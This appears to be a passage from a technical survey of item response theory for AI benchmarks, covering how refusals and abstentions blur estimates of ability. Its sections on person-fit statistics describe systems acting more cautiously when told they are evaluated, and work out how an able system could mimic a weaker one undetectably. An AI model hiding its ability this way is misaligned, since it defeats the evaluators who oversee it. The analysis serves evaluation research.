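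The item states that the economist lacks the knowledge, so the system does not need to judge the limits of its own knowledge. This keeps ability out of the result, but it also means the item tests what the system would choose for a character in a story. A system could pass every such item and still invent answers to factual questions because it does not recognize that it doesn't know the answers.

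Without instructions, the twelve systems had levels between −0.71 and 0.64, with seven below zero and five above. The table shows how three of them responded to instructions.

| Instructed level | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.2 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1.72 | −1.64 | −13.68 |
| −2 | −1.54 | −1.56 | −1.59 |
| −1 | −0.86 | −0.81 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.24 | −0.61 | 0.26 |
| +1 | 0.68 | −0.58 | 0.35 |
| +2 | 1.22 | −0.21 | 1.00 |
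| +3 | 1.67 | −0.18 | 1.39 |
| Correlation | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Gemma 3 followed the instructions closely, but its measured levels cover little more than half of the instructed range. No system's measured level went above 1.67, even when it was told to answer everything. The measured levels for a system's runs are therefore in roughly the right order, but they don't match the instructed levels in size.

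Llama 3.2 has a correlation of 0.95, although its level never rose above zero. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that it either resisted the instructions or was not capable enough to follow them. The easy items were meant to separate these two explanations, but following a graded instruction takes ability even when the items are easy.

The estimate of −13.68 for o1 has a standard error of 393. A huge range of low values fits o1's answers about equally well, so in practice its level in that run is not identified. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report a correlation above 0.95 without this run, but their published estimates give about 0.85.

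### Predicting success on other items

A stricter test is whether the limits help predict results on ordinary questions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues collected 360 questions, each with a passage. Half could be answered from the passage, and the correct response to the other half was to say that the question was unanswerable. For each system, they trained a program to predict success from each question's 18 ability demands, then trained it again with the question's rating for answering beyond one's knowledge included.

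The predictions were scored by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item the system got right than to a randomly chosen item it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

The average AUROC with only the ability demands was between 0.67 and 0.69, depending on whether the systems were instructed to be cautious, neutral or forward. Adding the tendency raised the average by 0.016 to 0.019. AUROC improved in 18 of the 27 published combinations of system and instruction. The largest gain was for Gemma 3 with instructions to answer freely, from 0.815 to 0.864.

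The gains may be small partly because one of the 18 ability scales already covers recognising what one does and does not know. The added rating may also work mainly by flagging unanswerable questions, which a system told to answer freely would tend to get wrong. Because the ratings describe the questions, the test shows that the ratings are informative, but not that a system's level on the story items carries over to real questions.

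A second test used six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams, that were not designed around a tendency. The researchers added ratings for three tendencies, leaving out the preference for red or blue. When the program was trained on other items from the same benchmarks, the ratings raised the average AUROC by only 0.0015, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). When it predicted results on a benchmark excluded from its training, the gain was 0.019 (p = 0.007), and ten of the twelve systems improved. This gain means that the program put about 19 more pairs in the right order out of every 1,000 pairs of one success and one failure.

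Both limits of each band seem to matter. Replacing each band with its midpoint lowered the AUROC by 0.009 to 0.017 on the 360 questions and by 0.007 to 0.008 on unseen benchmarks, although two of the nine differences were not statistically significant.

### A larger set of items

In October 2026, Romero and colleagues released rubrics and 8,376 items for 28 tendencies, ranging from risk aversion and cooperativeness to values such as tradition and security. Of these items, 252 concern answering beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4o wrote each item to separate two neighbouring levels, such as +1 and +2, which determined the intended band. GPT-5.1 then set the limits from the rubric and the finished item, without seeing the intended band.

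The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the items. For 83.2%, both limits were within one level of the intended ones. Agreement was worst for items meant to separate neutral systems from mildly biased ones, where about 8% of the bands matched. In the earlier study, every system without instructions was within one level of neutral in its tendency to answer beyond its knowledge, so these items matter most for ordinary systems.

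The new items also make little use of the two-sided model. Every intended band reaches one end of the scale, so each item effectively has a single limit, like a 2PL item whose probability of success either rises or falls as the tendency increases. An evaluator needs both kinds of item to locate a system on the scale.

Romero and colleagues note that the bands have no ground truth and that their own checks covered only internal consistency. They did not use the items to measure any AI system. They think the test of the rubrics will be whether they help explain and predict behaviour in other research.

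### Does a fitted quantity measure anything?

Voudouris and colleagues make a more basic objection to latent-variable models. They argue that, as researchers usually apply IRT to AI, a high difficulty means only that many systems failed the item, and a low ability means only that a system failed items that others solved. Neither estimate identifies the cause of the failures. Two items can have the same difficulty for unrelated reasons, so knowing the difficulty doesn't help researchers write a third item that is equally hard. The estimates also shift when researchers add or remove systems, although one system's capability cannot depend on which others they test.

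The same objection applies to willingness in the two-part model. An item has a high c because many systems declined it, so c cannot explain why they did.

Voudouris and colleagues do not think that these faults are inherent to IRT. In research on human memory, for example, theory predicts that a list is harder to recall if the distracting items are the same as the remembered ones but in a different order, so researchers can specify a cause of difficulty before anyone takes the test. They argue that AI evaluators should likewise define and measure the relevant features of the items in advance, independently of how systems perform. They also expect that performance will not always rise with some tendencies, since a system can be too honest for a task as well as too dishonest.

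Rubric-based limits meet part of this requirement because they exist before any system answers, stay the same when the set of systems changes, and give item writers a target. However, the critique and the method are not independent, since José Hernández-Orallo co-authored both, along with the ability rubrics and the October 2026 items.

The limits are still a language model's prediction of how an imaginary system with a given bias would behave. If that prediction is wrong, the estimate of τ will be wrong, and good agreement between annotators would not reveal the error. Showing that the limits reflect real causes requires changing a feature of the items and observing whether behaviour changes as the rubric predicts.

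Items that require the right amount of a tendency are easiest to build for risk-taking, because an item's payoffs and probabilities can be measured. An evaluator can raise a gamble's payout in steps and find the point at which a system starts to accept it. For the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, the corresponding feature is the probability that the system's answer is right. On a real question, that probability depends on the system's ability, so no single pair of limits on the right amount of the tendency can suit every system.

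## Estimating and checking the models with few AI systems

A school test may have thousands of students and a few dozen questions, but AI benchmarks have many items and few systems. The eight safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed have 5,067 usable items and at most 192 systems, and many studies have far fewer systems. Each item's difficulty and discrimination have to be estimated from the systems' scores on that item, a single column of the score matrix, so adding more items doesn't make those estimates more precise.

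In simulations with 25 to 1,000 systems, Takayama and Shimizu found that the error in the estimated item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of systems, so halving the error takes four times as many systems. The error in a system's estimated ability shrank in the same way with the number of items. Asking one system the same question many times reduces the random variation in its answers but does not increase the number of systems.

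In the two-part model, a shortage of systems most affects the estimate of ρ, the correlation between ability and willingness. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the analyst knows every system's ability and willingness exactly. With 30 independent systems, the estimate would still fall between about 0.17 and 0.73 in 95% of samples. With 192, the range would be 0.39 to 0.60, and adding items would not narrow either range.

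AI systems are not independent, either. The 192 systems come from 36 developers, and 36 of the systems belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. If all systems from one developer behaved alike, the data would contain 36 independent cases, and the range for ρ would widen to between 0.21 and 0.71.

### Marginal maximum likelihood

The usual way to fit an IRT model is marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over the latent variables as in the two-part model. The software typically works as follows:

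1. It starts with rough guesses for the difficulty and discrimination of every item.
2. It lays out a grid of possible abilities. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), for example, uses 61 points between −4 and 4.
3. For each system, it calculates the probability of the observed answers at every grid point, multiplies this by how common that ability is, and rescales the results to add up to 1.
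4. It refits each item's curve, dividing each system among the grid points in those proportions.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the estimates stop changing.

For example, a grid might have only three abilities, −1, 0 and 1, with 25%, 50% and 25% of systems at each. A system gets two items right, both with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The probability of this is 0.07 at the lowest ability, 0.25 at the middle one and 0.53 at the highest. After weighting these probabilities by the share of systems at each ability and rescaling them to sum to 1, the software counts the system as 0.07 of a system at −1, 0.45 at 0 and 0.48 at 1.

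The two-part model needs a grid for willingness as well, so 61 points become 61 × 61, or 3,721. Even one-dimensional fits can fail on large tables. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) ran a standard package on six benchmarks with 2,211 systems each. The package converged on the two benchmarks with fewer than 800 items but not on the four with more than 1,100. Their method, which estimates every ability directly, ran at least 41 times as fast as the fastest alternative, but they have not yet derived error bounds for its estimates.

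### What a prior adds

With few systems, some estimates are infinite. Suppose five systems have an ability of 1 and pass an item, and five have an ability of −1 and fail it. If the item's difficulty is 0, a steeper curve always fits these ten answers better, so the best-fitting discrimination (the curve's steepness) is infinite.

A prior, which sets in advance how plausible each value is, prevents this. The software then looks for parameters that fit the data well and are reasonably plausible. If the prior for the logarithm of the discrimination is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the best estimate in this example is about 1.9.

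To test how much priors helped, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their systems into two random halves and fitted a 2PL to each. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of it remained in the other. Averaged over ten splits, these items kept 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench without priors, and 68% and 76% with priors on discrimination and on the item intercept.

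Part of this improvement is automatic, because a prior lowers the highest estimates and they then have less room to fall in the second half. The result still shows that much of the discrimination estimated for the top items in an unregularised fit is due to chance. Random splits also tend to put systems from the same developer in both halves, so the retained share could be lower for a family of systems not in the data.

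Priors did not solve the problems with the more complex curves. The 4PL, whose ceiling parameter allows able systems to fail, never improved on the 2PL by the usual criteria. On several benchmarks it fitted worse than the simpler 3PL, which is impossible if the software has found the best fit. The largest of these models had about 5,000 parameters and was fitted to data from only about 170 systems. A willingness ceiling for each system would add fewer parameters than a ceiling for each item, but it would depend on the same poorly estimated curves.

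A prior can also determine how a model divides a quantity into parts, as it did in a study of coding agents. A coding agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools and prompts. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, split the ability of 166 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, into parts for the language model, the scaffold and the specific combination of the two. The split attributed 53% of the variance in ability to the language model and 38% to the scaffold.

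But 93 of the 111 language models appeared in only one scaffold, so for most agents the split between language model and scaffold depended more on the prior than on the data. Bulut repeated the analysis on 35 agents whose language models and scaffolds each appeared in at least two combinations. The language model's share rose to 81% and the scaffold's fell to 14%, with wide intervals of 54% to 93% and 2% to 39%. A statistical model that separates hidden non-attempts from inability faces a harder version of this problem, because each system has one ability and one willingness, and nobody can recombine them.

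### Recovering known values

The first check on a fitted model is to simulate data with known abilities and item parameters, fit the model to those data and compare the estimates with the known values. The largest such study for AI benchmarks, *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, July 2026), took item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks and simulated score matrices under three IRT models in 18,000 conditions.

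One study compared four ways of fitting the models. The two classical methods were marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters. The two faster methods were variational inference, which replaces the exact distribution of the parameters with a simpler one, and a neural network. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few systems or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. According to Bulut, the study found poor recovery of item parameters with 30 systems and advises analysts to simulate from their own fitted model.

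Bulut followed this advice with simulated leaderboards of 15 language models, 6 scaffolds and 200 or 500 tasks. The estimated abilities of whole agents, each a language model paired with a scaffold, had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. The separate contributions of language models and scaffolds were harder to estimate. When particular pairs differed greatly from the sum of their parts, the correlation was 0.82 to 0.84 for language models and 0.57 to 0.81 for scaffolds. Using 500 tasks instead of 200 helped little.

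The 95% intervals for untested pairs were also too narrow, containing the true value only 82% to 92% of the time. Bulut attributes this to having only six scaffolds, which made the uncertainty in each scaffold's effect look smaller than it was.

An analyst who wants to include a willingness term can run the same test on the two-part model, using the real number of systems and the real refusal rates. If ρ is set to 0.5 in the simulations and the estimates range from 0 to 0.9, there is too little data to estimate it. Recovering ρ accurately would show only that the software works when the model is true. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own simulation, which generated data from a 2PL and so could not show that real benchmarks follow one. A harder test is to generate data in which systems decline the items they would get wrong, as Pohl and Becker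 did, and then fit the two-part model to those data.

### Predicting hidden responses

Held-out prediction, which Stewart and colleagues used on HarmBench, tests a model on real responses that the analyst left out when fitting it. Suppose a system declines 30% of items while the average system declines 10%. A model without a separate willingness term for each system would predict 10%, for an average log-loss of 0.76 on whether this system declines. A model that predicts the system's own 30% rate would have a lower loss of 0.61.

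Such a gain would show that systems differ consistently in how often they decline. If knowing which items a system declined also improved predictions of whether it answered other items correctly, declining would carry information about ability. But the matrix contains no answers to declined items, so the test cannot check the competing models' predictions for those items, which is where the models disagree.

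Hiding scattered cells tests predictions about systems used to fit the model, while hiding whole systems tests whether the item parameters carry over to new ones. When Bulut hid entire agents, the fitted model predicted the success rates of 36 unseen pairs with an average error of 7.4 percentage points. This was slightly worse than a simple baseline, the average of the same language model's other agents, which had an error of 7.2 points.

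### Dependence between items

IRT models assume that items are independent once the latent variables are fixed. To test this, the analyst subtracts the predicted probability from each response and computes Q3, the correlation between the residuals for each pair of items across systems. If a group of systems refuses pathogen questions and the model has no term for refusal, those systems will do worse than predicted on all of these questions, and the residuals will correlate.

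Small samples make Q3 noisy. A benchmark with 5,000 items has about 12.5 million item pairs, and with 100 systems, around 34,000 of them would have a correlation beyond ±0.3 by chance. Q3 can also be biased, because the analyst uses the same responses to estimate the parameters and to compute Q3. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* reports such a bias with a sample of 48, and compares its Q3 values with those from data simulated under the fitted model.

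A latent-space model draws a map of the leftover dependence instead of listing millions of pairs. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, applied one to 1,348 systems and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The model gives every system and every item a position on the same two-dimensional map:

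P(correct) = σ(θᵢ + βⱼ − dᵢⱼ)

Here β is the item's easiness and d is the distance between the system and the item. If θ + β is 2, the chance of success is 0.73 at a distance of 1 and 0.27 at a distance of 3. Items that the same systems unexpectedly fail end up close together.

Many neighbouring items had the same correct answer. In a logic task called Web of Lies, one system got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 items with the answer "No" wrong. Another system did the reverse. Neither pattern looks like reasoning skill, and an overall score of about 50% would have hidden both.

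Luo and colleagues then added a term for how well each system does on items with a given correct answer. This removed much of the clustering and changed the rankings considerably. Two systems whose totals differed by only 14 items ranked 814th and 97th without the term in their scores, and 396th and 344th with it.

The second ranking may not be closer to the truth. In a separate test with 17 systems, Luo and colleagues compared rankings based on option labels, such as A or B, with rankings based on the full text of the options. Removing the estimated label effects lowered the correlation between these rankings from 0.98 to 0.88, so a term that describes a response habit well can still correct for it poorly.

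Adding the map to a model that already had terms for tasks and correct answers did improve its predictions. In a subset of 100 systems, log-loss on hidden responses fell from 0.354 to 0.332. For studying willingness, such a map would be most useful for choosing which replies to read. If hazardous questions formed a cluster far from certain systems, the analyst could check those systems' replies for refusals. The same cluster would appear if developers had removed the topic from the systems' training data. Luo and colleagues also note that their numerical checks do not establish a unique way of dividing scores into the model's terms.

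### Removing a developer's systems

Related systems can make a pattern look more general than it is. Takayama and Shimizu plotted estimated ability against average performance on high school government questions, and the systems fell into separate curved bands instead of one. Most systems in the upper band descended from Mistral's models. Hofmann and colleagues left fine-tuned, merged and distilled systems out of their IRT fits because clusters of near-copies could skew the results. They also removed relatives of the systems they planned to test.

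The simplest test of stability is to drop some systems and fit the model again. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) did this with 12 systems, removing one at a time, and concluded that the item difficulties were stable. This is a weak test because each new fit uses 11 of the original 12 systems, and those 11 may include systems closely related to the removed one.

Removing all of one developer's systems is a more demanding check, and it is especially useful for willingness because developers set refusal policies. Suppose the model estimates a negative ρ, and the ablest and most cautious systems all come from one developer. If ρ moves to zero when those systems are removed, the original estimate reflected that company's policy rather than a general relation between ability and willingness. Grouping systems by developer can miss shared ancestry, however. The 192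 systems in the safety study include several from Nous Research and NVIDIA that build on Meta's Llama.

### Person-fit

Person-fit statistics test whether one system's answers are consistent with its estimated trait level, whereas the checks so far concern the model as a whole. A system that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an unusual pattern of answers, even if its total score is ordinary.

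The statistic l_z starts from the log-likelihood l, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the observed answers. It then compares this with the value the model expects:

l_z = (l − expected l) / (standard deviation of l)

If four items have difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2 and each has a discrimination of 1, a system that gets exactly two right has an estimated ability of 0, whichever two they are. At that ability, its chances of success are 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. The expected log-likelihood is −1.90, with a standard deviation of 1.11.

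| Items passed | Log-likelihood | l_z |
|---|---|---|
| The two easiest | −0.88 | 0.9 |
| The two hardest | −6.88 | −4.5 |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether l_z could detect a system changing its behaviour during an evaluation. They used 196 HarmBench items, so the trait was refusal, not ability. In the altered runs, they told the system that it was being evaluated and should be more cautious than usual. This instruction applied to every item, only to the category of harm where the system was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

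Runs with an l_z of −0.87 or lower were flagged, a threshold that also flags 10% of 171 unaltered systems. The table also includes a second test, which re-estimates the trait from 40 items and compares the new estimate with an earlier one for the same system.

| Where the system became more cautious | Flagged by l_z | Flagged by either test |
|---|---|---|
| In its weakest category | 90% (28 of 31 runs) | 94% to 97% |
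| When a trigger phrase appeared | 97% (29 of 30 runs) | 94% to 97% |
| On every item | 35% (11 of 31 runs) | 94% to 97% |

Selective caution produces an odd mixture of strict and lenient answers, but uniform caution mostly does not, because a system that refuses more of everything looks like an ordinary system with a higher level of refusal. Uniform caution raised the estimated trait by a median of 1.69, on a scale where unaltered systems have a standard deviation of about 1, so comparing the new estimate with an earlier one was enough alone to detect 84% of the uniform changes. Selective caution raised the estimate by only 0.24 to 0.35.

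A false-positive rate of 10% is high if few systems misbehave. Among 100 systems of which five were selectively cautious, l_z would flag all or nearly all of the five, but also nine or ten of the other 95, so only about a third of the flags would be correct. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add that systems following a prompt are probably easier to catch than systems trained to vary their behaviour, and that future systems will need newly calibrated items.

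The experiment did not test systems that hide an ability, but the same reasoning applies to them. If a system skips a random 20% of items and the evaluator marks them wrong, it will fail some very easy items, and l_z may detect this. A system that instead fails every item above a chosen difficulty will not show these failures on very easy items. A low l_z can also have causes other than hiding, such as a gap in the system's knowledge or errors in the answer key.

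An earlier estimate helps only if the system was not already holding back at the time, and if the evaluator knows that both estimates describe the same system. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one commercial service, under an unchanged system name, gave different results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items than it had two months earlier. Ordinary variation would have accounted for about 2%.

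## What a table of responses cannot determine

Testing more AI systems and using better software would reduce estimation error, but many combinations of ability and willingness would fit even a matrix of exact success probabilities.

### Hidden non-attempts

In a matrix that records only right and wrong answers, the earlier trade between w and a is possible separately in every cell. If pᵢⱼ is the probability that system i gets item j right, the analyst can choose any willingness wᵢⱼ from pᵢⱼ up to 1 and set the chance of success on an attempt to:

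aᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ / wᵢⱼ

Any table of success probabilities is consistent with every system trying every item, because every wᵢⱼ can be set to 1. It is equally consistent with much lower willingness. If a non-attempt can succeed by luck, willingness can be lower than the success rate. For example, if non-attempts are random guesses on four-option items, a success rate of 0.56 allows any willingness from 0.41 to 1.

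Statisticians call such explanations observationally equivalent. As long as each system decides afresh on every item whether to try, the explanations predict the same distribution for the whole matrix, so no measure of fit can favour one over another. *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (2023) studies when responses determine each item's success curve, once the analyst has fixed the distribution of ability by convention. That curve is the product of willingness and ability, so even knowing it exactly would not separate the two factors.

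The analyst can narrow the range by assuming that each system has a single willingness for all items. Willingness then cannot be lower than the system's highest success rate, so a ceiling on easy items can serve as an estimate of it. The estimate depends entirely on that assumption. The table below shows how the success rates of the earlier system, with a willingness of 0.8 and an ability of 1, could also come from an ability of 3 and a willingness that falls as the items get harder.

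| Difficulty of the item | Success rate | Willingness, if ability is 1 | Willingness, if ability is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| −3 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| −1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.19 |

The two explanations imply the same willingness on the easiest items. On the hardest items, however, the system could succeed 12% of the time if its ability is 1 and 50% of the time if its ability is 3. Dividing every success rate by 0.80 gives 12% for the hardest items whichever explanation is true.

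An able system can also imitate a weaker one without leaving a ceiling. Suppose a system with an ability of 2 tries an item of difficulty b with probability σ(0 − b) / σ(2 − b). This probability is 0.98 at a difficulty of −4, 0.57 at 0 and 0.15 at 4. Multiplying it by the system's chance of success when it tries, σ(2 − b), gives σ(0 − b), which is the 1PL curve of a fully willing system with an ability of 0. The system's answers then follow the 1PL exactly, so a person-fit statistic such as l_z has no misfit to detect.

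### When the curves have a fixed shape

These examples let willingness vary in any way that reproduces the data. Requiring each curve to have a particular shape leaves fewer ways to trade willingness against ability without changing the fit. *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2026) shows that if no discrimination is zero and the abilities are not all equal, the parameters in its version of the 2PL are determined up to a harmless choice of scale. The analysis does not extend to the 3PL, which adds a floor for guessing and can allow such trades again.

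Maris and Bechger (2009), in *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model*, found one that occurs when all items have the same discrimination. With a discrimination of 1 and a floor of g, the 3PL can take this form:

P(correct) = (e^θ + g·e^b) / (e^θ + e^b)

Adding a constant k to e^θ for every test-taker and subtracting k from both e^b and g·e^b for every item leaves every probability the same, because the changes cancel in the numerator and in the denominator. For example, if e^θ is 1, e^b is 4 and g is 0.25, the probability is (1 + 1) / (1 + 4), or 0.40. With k = 1, e^θ becomes 2, e^b becomes 3 and g becomes 0, so there is no longer any guessing on this item, but the probability is still 2/5, or 0.40.

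Maris and Bechger illustrate the consequences with two imaginary psychometricians, George and Frederick, who analyse the same test. Fewer students have very low scores than a 1PL with normally distributed ability predicts. To explain this, George keeps the 1PL and supposes that the weakest students never sat the test. Frederick instead keeps the normal distribution and supposes that students guess. Both models fit perfectly and give identical predictions, so the responses cannot show whether anyone guessed.

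The same algebra applies to willingness if each system has its own ceiling, u, in a 1PL:

P(correct) = u·e^θ / (e^θ + e^b)

If every system starts fully willing (u = 1), the probabilities do not change when we add k to every e^θ, subtract k from every e^b, and lower each system's ceiling u to e^θ / (e^θ + k), where θ is its original ability. The table shows this for two systems and two items with k = 0.5.

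| | Everyone fully willing | Everyone holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of item 1 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Difficulty of item 2 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| First system | Ability 0.69, willingness 1 | Ability 0.92, willingness 0.80 |
| Second system | Ability 1.39, willingness 1 | Ability 1.50, willingness 0.89 |

In both columns, the first system succeeds on the two items with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, and the second with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.50. The trade works for any number of systems and items, even though each system's willingness is now the same on every item. The only limit is that k must be smaller than e^b for the easiest item. If that item has a difficulty of −5, k must be below 0.007, and the first system's willingness cannot fall below 0.99. Very easy items therefore help, but only if the analyst is justified in assuming constant willingness.

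Researchers disagreed about how far such failures extend. In *On the Unidentifiability of the Fixed-Effects 3PL Model*, San Martín, González and Tuerlinckx (2014) offered a proof that the item parameters of the 3PL are not identified when each test-taker's ability is a separate parameter. Noventa, Ye and colleagues, in *On the Identifiability of 3- and 4-Parameter Item Response Theory Models*, recount that Wu corrected this in 2016 by showing that, apart from the usual choice of scale, the model is identified if at least four test-takers have different abilities and at least two items have different discriminations. Maris and Bechger's case is thus an exception, though they point out that nearly equal discriminations can still cause problems in practice.

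The model is harder to identify when the distribution of ability, the point on which George and Frederick differ, is left free. *Identification of the 1PL Model with Guessing Parameter* shows that fixing one item's difficulty and floor at zero identifies the other item parameters but not the distribution of ability. Identifying the distribution as well requires further restrictions and an infinite number of items.

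Noventa and colleagues also show that, unless the analyst assumes a logistic curve, an item's ceiling can rise while the rest of its curve falls in proportion, independently for each item. This is the same trade between w and a, and only the assumption about the curve's shape rules it out.

Even an identified parameter can be almost impossible to estimate. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) points out that an item's floor depends on how often the weakest test-takers fail that item, so adding other items does not help. In a model closely related to the 3PL, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 64,000 test-takers reduced the floor's sensitivity to the prior from 0.310 to 0.033. The 3PL's floor was, if anything, harder to estimate. AI benchmarks include far fewer than 64,000 systems.

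*CurveShift* (2026), a study of progress in AI agents, had a similar problem with a 2PL model. It considered a term for newer systems doing better on hard items than their overall ability predicts. Because the newer systems were also more able, a steeper curve for hard items had nearly the same effect, and many combinations of the two fitted almost equally well. A term for one group's reluctance to attempt hazardous items would have the same form, and if that group were also unusually able, the term would be similarly hard to distinguish from the steepness of those items' curves.

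### Labelled refusals and the equal-fit theorem

If declined items have their own code and every answer is a real attempt, the remaining unknown is how the system would have done on the items it declined. Models such as the two-part and Mislevy–Wu models fill this gap in different ways.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that the observed data cannot show whether missingness depends on the unseen answers. For any fitted model in which it does, there is another in which missingness depends only on observed answers and which fits the observed data exactly as well. The two models generally make different predictions about the unseen answers.

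The proof rests on a way of splitting up the model. For one system, let r be the pattern of answered and declined items, y₁ the results on the answered items, and y₀ the results it would have had on the declined ones. The probability of all three is:

f(r, y₁, y₀) = f(r) × f(y₁ | r) × f(y₀ | y₁, r)

Here f(r) is the probability of the pattern of declining, and f(y₁ | r) is the probability of the observed results among systems with that pattern. The last term, f(y₀ | y₁, r), is the probability of the unseen results given the observed results and the pattern. When the analyst sums over all possible unseen results to get the likelihood of the observed data, this term adds up to 1, so it has no effect on fit.

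Molenberghs and colleagues keep f(r) and f(y₁ | r) from the original model and replace the last term with f(y₀ | y₁). Under this replacement, systems with the same observed results have the same chances on an unseen item, whichever items they declined. Two items are enough to show how it works. Suppose 200 systems all answer item 1, but some decline item 2:

| Result on item 1 | Item 2 right | Item 2 wrong | Item 2 declined |
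|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |

One model assumes that systems decline item 2 only when they would get it wrong. All 60 declined answers then count as failures, and 90 of the 200 systems, or 45%, could solve the item. The missing-at-random model assumes that systems that declined would have succeeded at the same rate as systems that answered and had the same result on item 1. The rates for the two item 1 results are 80% and 25%, which adds 16 and 10 successes and raises the total to 116 systems, or 58%. Both models reproduce all six counts in the table.

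When different systems decline different items, the counterpart still exists and is unique, but finding it usually takes an iterative calculation instead of a simple proportion.

The theorem also covers models in which latent variables affect both the answers and the declining. The two-part model has this form:

f(r, y) = ∫∫ f(y | θ, ξ) × f(r | θ, ξ) × φ(θ, ξ) dθ dξ

Here y contains the results on all items, seen and unseen. Averaging over θ and ξ leaves an ordinary joint distribution of r, y₁ and y₀, which the analyst can split and alter as before. The counterpart is usually not a 2PL or any other familiar model. *Generalized shared-parameter models and missingness at random* (Creemers, Hens and colleagues, 2011) shows which models with shared latent variables themselves satisfy the missing-at-random condition.

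This explains why Pohl and Becker found no measure of fit that could distinguish their simulated cases. The same limit applies to Robitzsch's comparison on PISA data, in which the Mislevy–Wu model fitted better than the two-part model. That result is evidence against the two-part model's particular curves and distributions. But some missing-at-random model fits those data just as well as the Mislevy–Wu model, so unless the analyst already accepts the family of models compared, the result is not evidence that students leave blank the items they would have got wrong.

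### Bounds on System A's ability

The theorem rules out a unique answer, but the data still exclude some values. System A got 56 of 100 items right and 14 wrong, and declined 30. If s is its success rate on the declined items, had it tried them, its success rate over all the items would be:

0.56 + 0.30 × s

The success rate the model would have on the declined items, s, must lie between 0 and 1, so the overall rate lies between 0.56 and 0.86. If the declined items are like the answered ones, s and the overall rate are both 0.80. An s of 0.50 gives an overall rate of 0.71 and fits the counts equally well.

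The width of this range is the share of items the system declined. More items would reduce the random error in the two ends but would not narrow the range. On SRE Bench, where Claude Fable 5.1 solved 28 of 262 tasks alone and fallback systems helped with 195 others, the range runs from 11% to 85%. The upper limit also holds only if every wrong answer was a real attempt. If some of System A's 14 wrong answers were hidden non-attempts, its success rate could be as high as 100%.

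Further assumptions narrow the range, and the analyst can state what each one buys:

- If System A would do no better on the declined items than on the answered ones, the upper limit falls from 0.86 to 0.80. This is reasonable for abstention out of doubt but not for refusals, which may fall on topics the system knows well.
- If the items have four options and the system would do at least as well as random guessing, s is at least 0.25 and the lower limit rises from 0.56 to 0.635.
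- If 20 of the declined items were refusals unrelated to difficulty, the system would have got about 16 of them right. If the other 10 were abstentions on which it would have done no better than usual, they add between 0 and 8 right answers. The overall rate is then between 0.72 and 0.80.

Another approach is to vary the doubtful assumption and report how the estimate responds, which statisticians call a sensitivity analysis. In the Mislevy–Wu model, δ measures how much more readily a system tries an item it would get right. If δ is the same for all items and the items are otherwise alike, the odds of success on answered items are e^δ times the odds on declined ones. System A's odds on answered items are 56 to 14, or 4, which gives these results:

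| δ | Success rate on the declined items | Success rate if it tried every item |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

Every row reproduces the 56 right, 14 wrong and 30 declined. Molenberghs (2009), in *Incomplete Data in Clinical Studies*, recommends this kind of analysis as a second step, after checking the fit to the observed data. The usual measures for comparing models don't assess their predictions for the unobserved data. He notes that a similar problem arises with latent-variable models even when no responses are missing, because they also describe something that was not observed.

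Molenberghs and colleagues give a real example in which the true result later became known. A month before Slovenia voted on independence from Yugoslavia, a government survey asked people whether they supported it and whether they would vote. Many answered "don't know". The share who would turn out and vote for independence was 0.694 if all these answers were counted as "no" and 0.904 if all were counted as "yes". Several models fitted the survey perfectly but filled in the missing answers very differently. The missing-at-random estimate was 0.892, while one earlier model in which missingness depended on the unseen answers gave 0.782. The actual result was 0.885.

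Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for using missing at random as the main analysis. It is good evidence about that survey, where "don't know" apparently did not conceal many opponents. The assumption is much less plausible for an AI system, which is supposed to abstain on the questions it would get wrong. The support for the estimate also came from the vote rather than from the survey table.

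### Goals, planning and simplicity

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied the closely related problem of inferring what people want from what they do when they do not always act rationally. They showed that choosing the simplest of the theories that fit equally well, as scientists often do, does not solve this problem.

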